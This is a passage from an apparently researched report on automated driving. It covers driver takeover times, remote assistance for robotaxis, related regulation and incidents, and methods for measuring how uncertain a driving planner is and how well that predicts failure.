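- switched off the automated system within 7–8 seconds
- looked at the mirror and the speedometer within 12–15 seconds.

Many people therefore switched off the system several seconds before they checked what was beside or behind them. Glances that show awareness of the traffic came up to five seconds later than those of people who had been driving manually. Even participants who had been monitoring the automated car reacted more slowly than the manual drivers.

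A glance is an imperfect measure because someone can look in a mirror without noticing a van, or may already have seen it through the side window. It is still more informative than a hand on the wheel. This measure also supports the proposed amendment to Regulation No. 185 that would require a user to demonstrate an appropriate response before the system gives up control.

### How people drive afterwards

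A quick takeover can be unsafe. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which people under time pressure or mental strain responded fast but braked or steered dangerously. Their own analysis did not cover takeover quality, and they warn that short takeover times may indicate danger because they occur mostly in emergencies.

*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) treats the period after the takeover as a separate phase, in which the driver has to resolve the situation and return to stable manual driving. It describes an experiment in which some participants braked but could do nothing else to prevent a collision. A test that measured only the time to first braking would have counted them as successful. The paper also cites researchers who found that drivers could hardly ever regain stable control in some situations, and who recommended that the car stop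 without requesting a takeover. One of the amendments proposed in October 2026 would require much the same when time is too short.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, concludes that takeovers usually improve as the available time rises above what the driver needs, but get worse if it becomes much too long. Drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm and ignore it. Researchers also disagree about what a good takeover is. Some count a large safety margin to the car ahead as a success, while others point out that drivers may achieve it by braking so abruptly that they frighten everyone on board.

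### What ten seconds is enough for

The ten-second wait in Regulation No. 157 is long enough for most people who are awake to complete the physical part of the handover. In the study by Kuehn and colleagues, at least 90% of heavily distracted drivers had switched off the system within eight seconds. But after ten seconds, more than 10% had not yet made the glances that indicate awareness of the traffic. No experiment gives a general figure for the share of people who are driving safely by then, because researchers have not agreed on how to measure it.

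Recommended times also vary. Liang and colleagues found suggestions from 5 to 15 seconds, depending on the people, the traffic and how researchers defined success. An earlier review of 17 studies judged 10 seconds adequate, though it noted that the driver's condition could change the answer. The 7 seconds common in experiments looks too short for a distracted person. Older drivers in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15, but that doesn't show they needed the extra time.

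Slow responses matter more for safety than the average response. Takeover times have a long tail because no one can respond in less than zero seconds, but some people take much longer than most. Suppose half of all distracted users take over within 5 seconds and 90% within 8, and that the times follow a log-normal distribution, a common curve with such a tail. About 3% would still not have taken over after 10 seconds, and roughly 1 in 700 after 15. If a fleet issued 100,000 transition demands a month to such users, about 3,000 would still be unanswered when the ten-second wait ended.

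Even this calculation leaves out people who are asleep, ill or unconscious, because they don't fit the same curve. Zhang and colleagues stress that such extreme cases may cause crashes, and that their data can't establish a safe time limit.

Drivers who have been asleep should get a separate time allowance for taking over. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), researchers let participants sleep in a simulated car with the backrest reclined to 45 degrees. To request a takeover, the car raised the backrest, sounded a tone, and announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. The tone repeated every five seconds and became continuous for the last five, after which the car stopped. The 30-second warning is three times as long as the wait in Regulation No. 157, which does not allow sleeping.

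Ten seconds is therefore a reasonable minimum for an alert adult to resume driving, but a poor estimate of when the system can safely give up control. A ten-second warning works only if the car can keep driving until the person is ready, or stop on its own.

### What simulators cannot show

Only 5 of the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues analysed used a real car. Simulators let researchers repeat the same near-collision safely, but participants know nobody will get hurt. They may react more slowly because they feel less danger, or faster because they expect something to happen in an experiment. Zhang and colleagues think simulators are better at showing which conditions slow people down than at giving exact takeover times.

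Takeover times in real cars differ from those in the laboratory, according to Liang and colleagues. They cite 1,143 takeovers in vehicles from four manufacturers, whose average times were between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. This doesn't prove that people are quicker on real roads, because the drivers and situations may have been quite different from those in the laboratory.

The simulated cars were also unusually reliable. Kuehn and colleagues programmed theirs to recognise all its limits and never give a false alarm, and told the participants so. Real cars may not warn people in time. In tests with two real vehicles, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) recorded takeover requests an average of only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before the cars left their lane. People in the pooled experiments took almost five times as long just to touch the controls.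 A driver already watching the lane markings might have corrected the car before the warning, but one who relied on the warning would have had almost no chance of keeping the car in its lane.

Small samples also limit what researchers can say about people who are slow to take over. If Kuehn and colleagues divided their participants evenly, each group had 15 people, and the slowest tenth of takeovers may have come from only two or three of them. Many other experiments had about 20 participants in total. An experiment needs 299 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one person from the slowest 1% of the population.

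### Why reliable systems make people less ready

Boredom over months of uneventful driving is the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. Eriksson and Stanton's participants received a request every 30 to 45 seconds, and those of Kuehn and colleagues received one in every drive of about five minutes. If a car needs help once every 5,000 kilometres and its owner uses the automated system for 10,000 kilometres a year, the owner takes over twice a year. If the system were ten times as reliable, the owner would take over once in five years and would probably have forgotten what the warning sounds like.

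The better system still causes fewer dangerous moments overall, unless people become more than ten times as likely to fail when they have to take over. But a manufacturer can't assume that its users will respond as well as people in a laboratory, and it loses some of the benefit of each improvement.

This problem is harder for supervising drivers, because they must notice the mistake themselves. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to intervene when necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. The operator had been looking at a phone and looked back at the road about one second before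 the impact. The car gave a warning only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about "automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. Supervising the car was the operator's job, so the crash is a reason not to expect more vigilance from someone driving home from work.

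NHTSA found the same pattern among private owners in an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system, that it closed in April 2024. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for ten seconds or more. Most drivers in the crashes it analysed braked or steered late or not at all. An inattentive driver can therefore crash even when a hazard is visible for ten seconds. The figures cover only drivers who crashed, so they don't show how often supervision fails.

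A level 3 system avoids part of this problem, because people are much better at responding to an alarm than at supervising constantly. However, the alarm may be rare, and the person may be less ready to take over when it comes.

### Warnings, monitoring and practice

People take over 1.41 seconds sooner when the warning includes a sound or vibration, a difference of 39 metres of road at 100 km/h. This supports the requirement in Regulation No. 157 for more than a visual signal. Warnings that indicate where the danger is did not shorten takeover times in the pooled data, although they might help people choose the right response.

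Advance notice also seems to help. People who could anticipate a request took over about half a second sooner, which favours designs that announce the end of the motorway section a few minutes ahead. The car can't give such early notice of an unmarked lane closure, because it can't announce the closure until it detects the cones.

Practice made drivers' second takeover one second faster than their first, about as large an improvement as any other measure produced. But the second takeover came in the same session or in a repeat of the same scenario soon afterwards, so it is unknown whether the benefit would last until a real emergency two years later. Manufacturers could offer regular practice in safe conditions, as airlines do for pilots, though car owners may not be willing to take part.

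Driver monitoring could also help by adjusting the handover to the person. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long the driver needs to take over at that moment, then add a buffer for resolving the situation. They found that a driver's physical readiness and gaze are the best-tested predictors, while measures such as heart rate are promising but less reliable. Across the studies they compared, people took 2.65 seconds on average to take over, and the recommended time included another 6 seconds as a buffer, so most of the recommended time is for resolving the situation after the person touches the controls.

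This proposal is limited because the car can give the user more time only by detecting the problem earlier, and monitoring the driver does not help it detect the cones sooner. If the system predicts that the user needs 14 seconds and the closure is 11 seconds away, the car has to slow down or stop by itself. Monitoring may be more useful before the request. For example, the car could tell the user to put down a phone, or it could end automated driving while there is still plenty of time. Liang and colleagues consider adaptive handovers promising but want more research, and the evidence that monitoring predicts slow takeovers does not yet show that it prevents crashes.

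### What happened to level 3 cars on sale

Germany's two best-known level 3 systems left the market in 2026, mainly for commercial reasons. Mercedes-Benz had introduced Drive Pilot in 2022 for the S-Class and the EQS. BMW followed in March 2024 with Personal Pilot L3, a €6,000 option for the 7 Series, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. Both systems let people watch a film in slow motorway traffic. BMW's worked only up to 60 km/h, while Mercedes had raised its limit in Germany to 95 km/h by the end of 2024.

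In January 2026, Mercedes paused Drive Pilot and left it out of the revised S-Class. Dnistran, in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, quotes a company spokesman as saying that it didn't have "much benefits" for customers. In the United States, Drive Pilot cost $2,500 a year and worked only by day, in good weather, at up to 40 mph on certain motorways in California and Nevada. According to WardsAuto, Mercedes also cited the difficulty of getting level 3 systems certified state by state.

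BMW dropped its level 3 system from the new 7 Series that spring. Its head of development, Joachim Post, said demand was too low to make a profit, according to BMWBLOG. The system did not work in construction zones, in rain or below 3°C. BMW now offers hands-free level 2 driving instead. This costs €1,450 on the iX3 and works at up to 130 km/h on motorways, but drivers must keep watching the road. In November, Padeanu (2026) reported in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* that the company was still developing level 3.

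Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot and Fiat, also shelved a level 3 system before selling it, because of cost, technical challenges and uncertain demand. *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports this and cites analysts who think level 3 systems are expensive and work in too few places.

Early in the year, Mercedes was still developing a level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph. By November, its technology chief was talking about skipping level 3 and going straight to level 4, with production cars some time after 2030, according to 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026).

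None of the companies gave failed handovers as a reason for the withdrawals, so the withdrawals are not evidence that people took over badly. But the human fallback probably made the product harder to sell. heise's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* lists the need to be ready to take over within a few seconds among the reasons that few customers would pay thousands of euros for it. Buyers get little for that money, since they can't sleep while the system is driving and can use it only in traffic jams.

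The low speeds also made handovers less important to safety. At 60 km/h, a car braking at 4 m/s² stops in 35 metres and just over four seconds, well within a ten-second wait. At 130 km/h it needs 163 metres and nine seconds, and a stationary car in a live lane is far more dangerous when traffic is moving that fast. Even a spotless record from these cars, and from China's first level 3 models with their own speed limits, would not show how well ordinary owners take over at full motorway speed.

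## People who help from a distance

A level 4 car has no fallback user, so when its software has low confidence in what to do, the car can request help from a person in an office hundreds of miles away. Robotaxi companies rely on this remote help every day. It is the closest practice on public roads to a planner that hands over control when its confidence is low, although most operators insist that their cars never hand over the driving.

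### Four kinds of remote support

Companies and regulators use many overlapping terms for this work. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British paper from October 2026 sorts them into four groups. The last column shows how each group applies to the unmarked lane closure.

| Kind | What the distant person does | Who drives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disables an automated feature until someone lifts the block | Nobody uses the feature | After several cars enter the closure, the operator turns off motorway driving |
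| Remote fleet management | Observes vehicles without driving them | The system | A dispatcher notices that a car has stopped near the cones |
| Remote assistance | Provides information or advice | The system | An agent confirms that the lane is closed and suggests merging behind the van |
| Remote driving | Performs the dynamic driving task | The distant person | Someone steers the car around the truck by video |

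Assistance can be hard to distinguish from driving. Suppose the car has stopped behind the cones, and a person watching the video draws a route around the truck on a screen. The dynamic driving task includes planning manoeuvres, so this person has arguably done part of it. In an issues paper that preceded its 2023 advice on remote driving, the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, tentatively defined a driver as someone who performs "all or any" of that task. Read literally, this definition could include the person who drew the route.

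Operators say that helping a vehicle from a distance is not the same as driving it. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told US Senator Edward Markey that its specialists only give advice, and that the lorry follows it only if it can find a safe way to. The robotaxi company Motional lets an agent suggest two lane changes in a row to get past a blockage, but its system makes the lane changes and can refuse the suggestion.

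A useful test for telling remote assistance from remote driving is who has to prevent a collision in the next second. If a worker steps out from behind the truck and the car brakes by itself, the person who drew the line was assisting, but if someone in the office has to press a brake to keep the worker safe, that person was driving.

By this test, Tesla's staff sometimes drive. Tesla told Markey in a letter that they can take direct control of a robotaxi as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 mph and then driving at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that would let an agent prompt a stopped car to creep onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles. Waymo says in its letter that nobody there can drive a car remotely and that the tool has never been used outside training. The tool is a borderline case because the agent would determine the steering and Waymo doesn't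 say in the letter whether the car would still brake for an obstacle.

A service's label does not establish whether its remote staff only give advice or also drive. A standard for low-speed shuttles, sold by BSI, uses "remote support" for both advice and temporary driving.

### From question to answer

The companies' letters to Markey describe much the same process:

1. The car meets a scene that it cannot settle. Motional's cars have usually stopped or slowed to a crawl by this point. Waymo's may keep driving, and may ask even when the system could confidently proceed.
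2. The system sends a question along with a view of the scene. Zoox's staff can also see what the car intends to do.
3. Software assigns the request to a free agent with the right training.
4. The agent answers the question, approves the car's plan or suggests another path.
5. The system compares the answer with what its sensors now detect, then follows it, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's demonstration videos, the car waits before taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it.
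6. The agent moves on to another car, and the company keeps a record of the exchange.

Remote assistance avoids the most dangerous part of an ordinary handover, when someone has to stop watching a film and take the wheel of a moving car. A remote agent studying a stationary scene can take a few seconds to think.

Waymo says that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the agent needs to review the scene. On a motorway, a car going 100 km/h travels 139 metres during a five-second wait. A car that detects the cones from 300 metres away therefore has to start slowing as if no answer will come. Aurora says it designs its lorries to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody responds.

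### Germany's technical supervision

Since 2021, sections 1d to 1l of Germany's Road Traffic Act have allowed vehicles to operate without a driver in approved areas if a person called the "technical supervision" can switch the system off and approve manoeuvres. This person does not have to watch the vehicle continuously.

The Act places the first duty on the vehicle, which must detect when it has reached one of its limits and then bring itself to a minimal risk condition, stopped in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. It must do the same if it loses its secure connection to the supervisor.

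If a vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as crossing a solid line to get past cones, it must stop, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre, which the vehicle then carries out, if it would not endanger traffic. For some other difficulties, the supervisor may specify a manoeuvre instead of choosing from the vehicle's proposals. The vehicle must still check the instruction and refuse it if it would put people in danger.

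The law is stricter than the American practice because the vehicle must reach safety before it requests a supervisor's help. A slow answer therefore delays the vehicle but should not create a new hazard. The vehicle's keeper must also record how often and when a supervisor released an alternative manoeuvre, and give those records to the authorities on request.

### Rules elsewhere

EU law has a similar role, the remote intervention operator. DGITM (2024), the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility, quotes the definition from Regulation 2022/1426. A remote intervention operator may do the tasks of an on-board operator from a distance when it is safe, but "shall not drive the fully automated vehicle". Tesla's direct control, even at walking pace, would not fit that definition.

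Regulation No. 185 contains much less about remote support. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) counts 19 uses of "remote" in the draft submitted for the June vote, where only "remote termination" had a definition. The UN group's May 2026 list of future work includes remote assistance among the items the original texts did not address.

The experts could not agree on definitions for the guidance document either. A later proposal, on GlobalAutoRegs, explains that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" were intended to mean the same thing. Both apply when a system needs support with tactical functions while it continues to perform the entire driving task. But tactical functions, which include deciding on manoeuvres, are part of that task, so the explanation makes sense only if the system treats the remote helper's answer as information and still makes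 the decision itself.

Another British proposal would nevertheless allow a manufacturer to rely on remote intervention to follow a police officer's instructions, or to let the officer drive the car.

Britain now wants the UN group to agree on the four categories and define them in a supplement that adds no requirements. New requirements might come later. One of them, so far only a suggestion, would set out how a system must perform when expected remote support does not arrive, which would fill the most serious gap.

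California's rules are more specific. Its DMV sets training requirements for remote staff, and Nuro, which develops driverless technology, says the department reviews the company's California-based assistants before adding them to the relevant permits. The utilities commission makes robotaxi companies report "stoppage events", in which a car stops for at least two minutes and needs outside help to proceed. The state law that created notices of noncompliance also requires companies to staff an emergency line and to direct their vehicles to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's message.

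NHTSA plans to include a chapter on "Remote Assistance and Operational Oversight" in its updated federal guidance, which will be voluntary. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027. Senator Markey, who considers the lack of federal standards dangerous, announced a bill that would cover where remote staff work, their qualifications, communication delays and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

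### Staff numbers, delay and workload

Waymo's letter of 17 February 2026 gives the best public figures. About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. That is roughly one agent for every 43 cars, though some of the cars would have been parked or charging. About half the agents worked in the United States, in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half in two cities in the Philippines. Waymo reserved the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions, for a specialised US team.

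The one-way delay in sending information was typically 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, treats this difference as a safety risk and collects figures from other companies. Nuro reported 200 milliseconds, while May Mobility, which operates driverless shuttles, reported up to 140 on average and 500 at worst. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

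A delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters for remote assistance when the agent takes several seconds to answer and the car keeps monitoring the road. It matters more for remote driving. The Senate report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and at Tesla's limit of 10 mph a car covers 1.3 metres in that time. Tesla's missing figure would therefore be the most useful to have.

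Much less is known about workload. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Waymo assesses its agents on correctness and handling time, and withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake. Assessing handling time could encourage hasty answers, though the risk of losing certification could discourage them. The letters contain no measurements of how agents perform when busy or tired.

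Human-factors specialists had already asked for this kind of evidence in 2021. GlobalAutoRegs records that they warned the UN working party not to assume that remote handling was a viable backup, and recommended a separate safety case for each use.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

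The car acted correctly until a remote agent answered its question wrongly. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so the agent's mistake was not unusual, but someone whose job is to answer such questions should do better than passing drivers. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff cannot explain the error. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

This incident exposes a problem with the assurance that cars will reject bad advice. The check works well for advice about where to go. For example, a car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because it can detect the cyclist independently. The check works poorly when the car needs help identifying something. In this case, the software could not identify with confidence what the sensors had detected, so the car had little basis for overruling the answer about the bus.

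A partial remedy would be for the system to require a second agent's agreement, or stronger evidence from its own sensors, before accepting an answer that lets it proceed. Waiting behind a bus whose lights are off causes a short delay, but passing one that is loading children could kill someone. The extra check would make vehicles wait more and give the agents more work.

### When many cars ask at once

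On 20 December 2025, a power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some cars also sent requests for a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go.

At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above the usual volume and answers slowed down. Waymo (2026) told the California utilities commission that cars waiting for confirmation stood still at dark intersections. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had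 to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

Staffing for normal days fails here because many cars can need help at once. If each of the 829 cars sends one request an hour, spread evenly, and each answer takes 30 seconds, seven agents could handle them all. If every car sends its request within the same minute, all 70 of Waymo's agents would need about six minutes to clear the queue, even if they ignored every other city. A car that got its answer might reach another dark signal two streets later and join the queue again.

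The city's account is harsher. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 separate incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, one of which lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after the service had supposedly stopped. The agency warns that its records are incomplete because staff had more urgent work than recording incidents.

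Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. That is a fair description of the late suspension, but requiring confirmation at some dark signals was a software design choice, and Waymo's remedies changed both operations and software. Waymo now has an alert for surges in confirmation requests, and it can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there need to request confirmation less often. At a later city hearing, the company apologised and agreed that operators rely too much on emergency crews to move disabled cars, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

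San Francisco wants regulators to go further and require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, along with joint exercises to test them. This seems a modest request, since the city expects earthquakes, which could disable both the mobile network and the traffic lights.

Cars can also stop together for reasons unrelated to remote staff. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the roads of Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" (The Express Tribune, 2026), and some passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Nothing published so far connects this to a queue of requests, but the result was similar. A hundred cars stopping at once can block a city, even if each stop would be safe on its own.

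### Sound judgment or a hidden weakness?

The strongest argument for remote assistance is that it divides the work sensibly. Software can monitor every direction continuously, while people are good at interpreting strange scenes. Remote agents do not have to supervise for hours, which people do badly, or take over at speed. Waymo says its system resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, and that requests per mile have fallen over time. Motional uses the plans its agents have reviewed as training data, so similar scenes should need less help in future.

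Markey's office replies that nobody outside the industry can check how much the cars depend on this help, because all seven companies it asked refused to say how often they use it. The frequency can't be worked out from their other figures. Motional reports that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026, but a falling share doesn't mean the total fell. Waymo's staffing works out at about 34 trips per agent-hour. If each answer takes 30 seconds, the agents could be handling anywhere from almost no requests to three or four per trip.

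Waymo reports that over 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious or worse injuries than human drivers in the same areas. The cars achieved this with help from remote staff. The record is therefore good evidence that the service is safe as it operates now, but weaker evidence that a fleet ten times as large would be safe with the same number of remote staff.

However, a high rate of requests for help would not prove that a car is unsafe, because a cautious system makes more of them than a reckless one. A regulator that penalised every request would encourage developers to let their cars proceed when uncertain. Publishing how long cars wait, where they wait, and how often the answer is wrong would be more informative. The UN's reporting rules appear to have an entry for situations that a feature could get through only with remote interaction, but the guidance doesn't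 explain how to use it.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith accepts that a car is level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help. But he argues that level 3 is the better description if the car simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, because it is relying on a person to finish the job. Waymo describes its agents as advisers whom the car does not need, yet it told the California commission that its cars wait at dark signals until an agent deals with the request, so in those cases the advice worked more like permission.

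The industry would answer that stopping is itself the safe fallback. But under the draft UN guidance, even a stop in the lane can count as a mitigated risk condition, so a car could meet the definition while blocking an ambulance. Smith has argued for four years that SAE J3016 should include a minimum standard for such stops.

Even a perfect remote service would help only cars that request it. Waymo's cars in Phoenix did not recognise the ramp closure signs, and nothing prompts a car to request help if it has not detected a problem.

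## How a planner's uncertainty is measured and how well it predicts failure

In an uncertainty-triggered handover, the system computes an uncertainty score and requests help when the score passes a threshold. This works if the score rises before the planner makes a mistake and stays low the rest of the time. Researchers have tried several ways to compute the score, mostly in simulators. The better methods predict failure well above chance, but they also raise far more false alarms than a human fallback watching a film in the car would tolerate.

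### Uncertainty from chance and from lack of knowledge

Suppose the motorway car is trying to merge, and the driver of the van alongside may or may not make room. Even a planner trained on every recorded merge could not predict which, because the van driver may not have decided yet. Engineers call this aleatoric uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that comes from chance in the world and that more training data does not reduce.

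Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. If the training recordings contain no lane closures without signs, training has done little to shape the planner's output for such a closure, so the output may be close to arbitrary. Adding recordings of these closures would reduce this uncertainty.

Only epistemic uncertainty indicates an unfamiliar scene. Aleatoric uncertainty, such as doubt about what another driver will do, is high in any dense traffic, but a planner may handle it well by slowing slightly until the driver's intention becomes clear. A system that requested a takeover whenever it could not predict another driver would request one on nearly every slip road. Many uncertainty scores mix the two kinds.

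### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. When the system gives paths a 90% chance of being safe, about 90% of them should turn out to be safe. To measure calibration error, engineers group predictions by confidence, find the gap between the average confidence and the share correct in each group, and average the gaps. If half the predictions have 95% confidence but are right only 85% of the time, and the other half have 60% confidence and are right 60% of the time, the error is 0.05.

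Confidence estimates tend to become poorly calibrated in new conditions. Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, tested calibration on a small physical racing car in darkness, with blurred images, with biased steering and with delayed processing. The best existing method had an average calibration error of 0.184. Their method reduced it to 0.116, mainly by lowering confidence when the camera image looked unusual.

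A planner's uncertainty score must separate failures from successes as well as be well calibrated. A planner that fails once in 1,000 scenes and always reports 99.9% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its score is the same in every scene, so it can't be used to identify the dangerous one. The usual measure of separation is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

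*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that take in images and text, including Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA model that also plans paths. On 1,000 questions from French driving theory tests, the models answered 46–56% correctly, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.57. The model with the lowest calibration error also had the lowest AUROC, so its confidence was about right on average but useless for finding its mistakes. A planner built on such a model could have the same weakness, although the study tested exam questions rather than driving.

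*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on the confidence these models state in words. When the researchers varied parts of a model's written reasoning, its stated confidence in its visual perception hardly changed in roughly 64–73% of cases. Training the model for better calibration raised that share to 70–79%.

### Disagreement among several planners

Engineers can detect epistemic uncertainty by training several planners and comparing them. The planners learn much the same behaviour for situations with many recordings, but may disagree in situations with few.

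Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, built an early version called robust imitative planning:

1. They trained several imitation planners, each on a different random sample of the same recordings.
2. Each planner gave a candidate path a score, log *q*, for how likely an expert driver would be to take it.
3. The variance of these scores across the planners served as the measure of uncertainty.
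4. In the most cautious version, the system chose the path whose lowest score was highest, so a very low score from one planner could rule a path out.
5. If the variance was still above a threshold, the system could request that the driver take over.

If three planners score a path at −1.9, −2.0 and −2.1, the variance is 0.007. At the unmarked closure they might score it at −2, −4 and −9, which gives a variance of 8.7.

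The planners learned in one simulated town and then drove on roads unlike any in it. At roundabouts, the cautious version completed 42% of trips without an infraction, compared with 20% for a single planner of the same type. Filos and colleagues also collected 50 scenes per method that ended in a crash and looked at the uncertainty four seconds before the crash. Disagreement among planners was a useful warning sign at that point, but a single planner's uncertainty score was not.

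Four seconds is only about half the time that 90% of the heavily distracted drivers in the German insurers' study needed to switch off the system. When Filos and colleagues tested requests for help, the simulator's autopilot answered them, so the test did not include delays caused by driver distraction.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) later reported that such groups of models, known as ensembles, detected most misbehaviours in simulation without any false alarms, even with few members. The drawback is that a manufacturer has to train several models and run them in every car, as *Mimir* (2025) points out.

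An option that needs less computation is to draw many candidate paths from one planner and measure how widely they spread. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) did this with a diffusion planner, which refines random noise into a path. A simple rule based on the spread raised the driving score on a simulator benchmark by only 1.7%. A wide spread can also reflect an ordinary choice, such as whether to merge ahead of a van or behind it.

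### Inputs unlike the training data

A system can also check whether a scene resembles the training data, without looking at the planned path. Engineers take the numbers that represent each training scene inside the network, compress them, and fit a statistical model of which combinations were common. A new scene gets a high score if its combination is improbable under that model.

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, applied this to two systems. For LaneSegNet, which maps lanes, the better of these scores predicted poor maps with an AUROC of 0.73. For VAD, an end-to-end planner, they counted a failure when the path was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's or introduced a collision. The scores predicted these failures with AUROCs of only 0.50 and 0.53, about the same as chance.

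Unfamiliar scenes are not always difficult. A planner may easily handle an empty motorway under an orange sky, yet make mistakes at a familiar but crowded junction. The test was also somewhat unfavourable to the method, because VAD's training and test scenes came from the same collection, so few test scenes would have been unfamiliar. Detecting unfamiliar inputs may still help when a car leaves its operational design domain, but it is a poor way to predict bad plans.

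In the racing-car experiment, Mao and colleagues had a network compress and rebuild each camera image, and treated a poor reconstruction as a sign that the scene was unfamiliar. They expected to need a separate score for mechanical faults, which do not affect the camera. But a steering fault soon pushed the car into positions where the view was unusual, so the image score picked up most of those faults too. On a motorway, this might be too late, because the score detects the fault only after the car has moved out of position.

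### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's unreliable confidence into a set of possible outcomes with a guaranteed error rate. For a monitor that judges planned paths, the simplest version works as follows:

1. Engineers collect *n* scenes with known outcomes that the model did not see in training.
2. For each scene, they compute how far the model was from the truth. If a path led to a crash and the model gave "unsafe" a 30% chance, the score is 0.7.
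3. They choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 scenes and α = 0.1, this is the 90th.
4. In a new scene, the monitor keeps every outcome whose score does not exceed that threshold. The set may contain "safe", "unsafe", both or neither, and the monitor raises an alarm if it contains "unsafe".

The guarantee, P(true outcome in set) ≥ 1 − α, follows from how the scores rank. If the new scene comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds for any model, although a bad model's sets will nearly always contain both outcomes.

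A monitor can be accurate on average and still miss the failures that matter. If 2% of scenes are unsafe, a monitor that labels every scene "safe" is right 98% of the time and meets a 90% guarantee. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates separate thresholds for safe and unsafe paths and gives more weight to calibration scenes that resemble the current one.

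The test covered 15,321 simulated scenes and counted a path as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds caused a collision. Without calibration, the vision-language model Qwen flagged 4.6% of unsafe paths. With calibration, it flagged 89.6% of them, but also 51.8% of safe paths. Only a quarter of the alarms were correct, even though about 16% of the paths in this test were unsafe. The guarantee limits how many unsafe paths the monitor misses, but not how many false alarms it raises.

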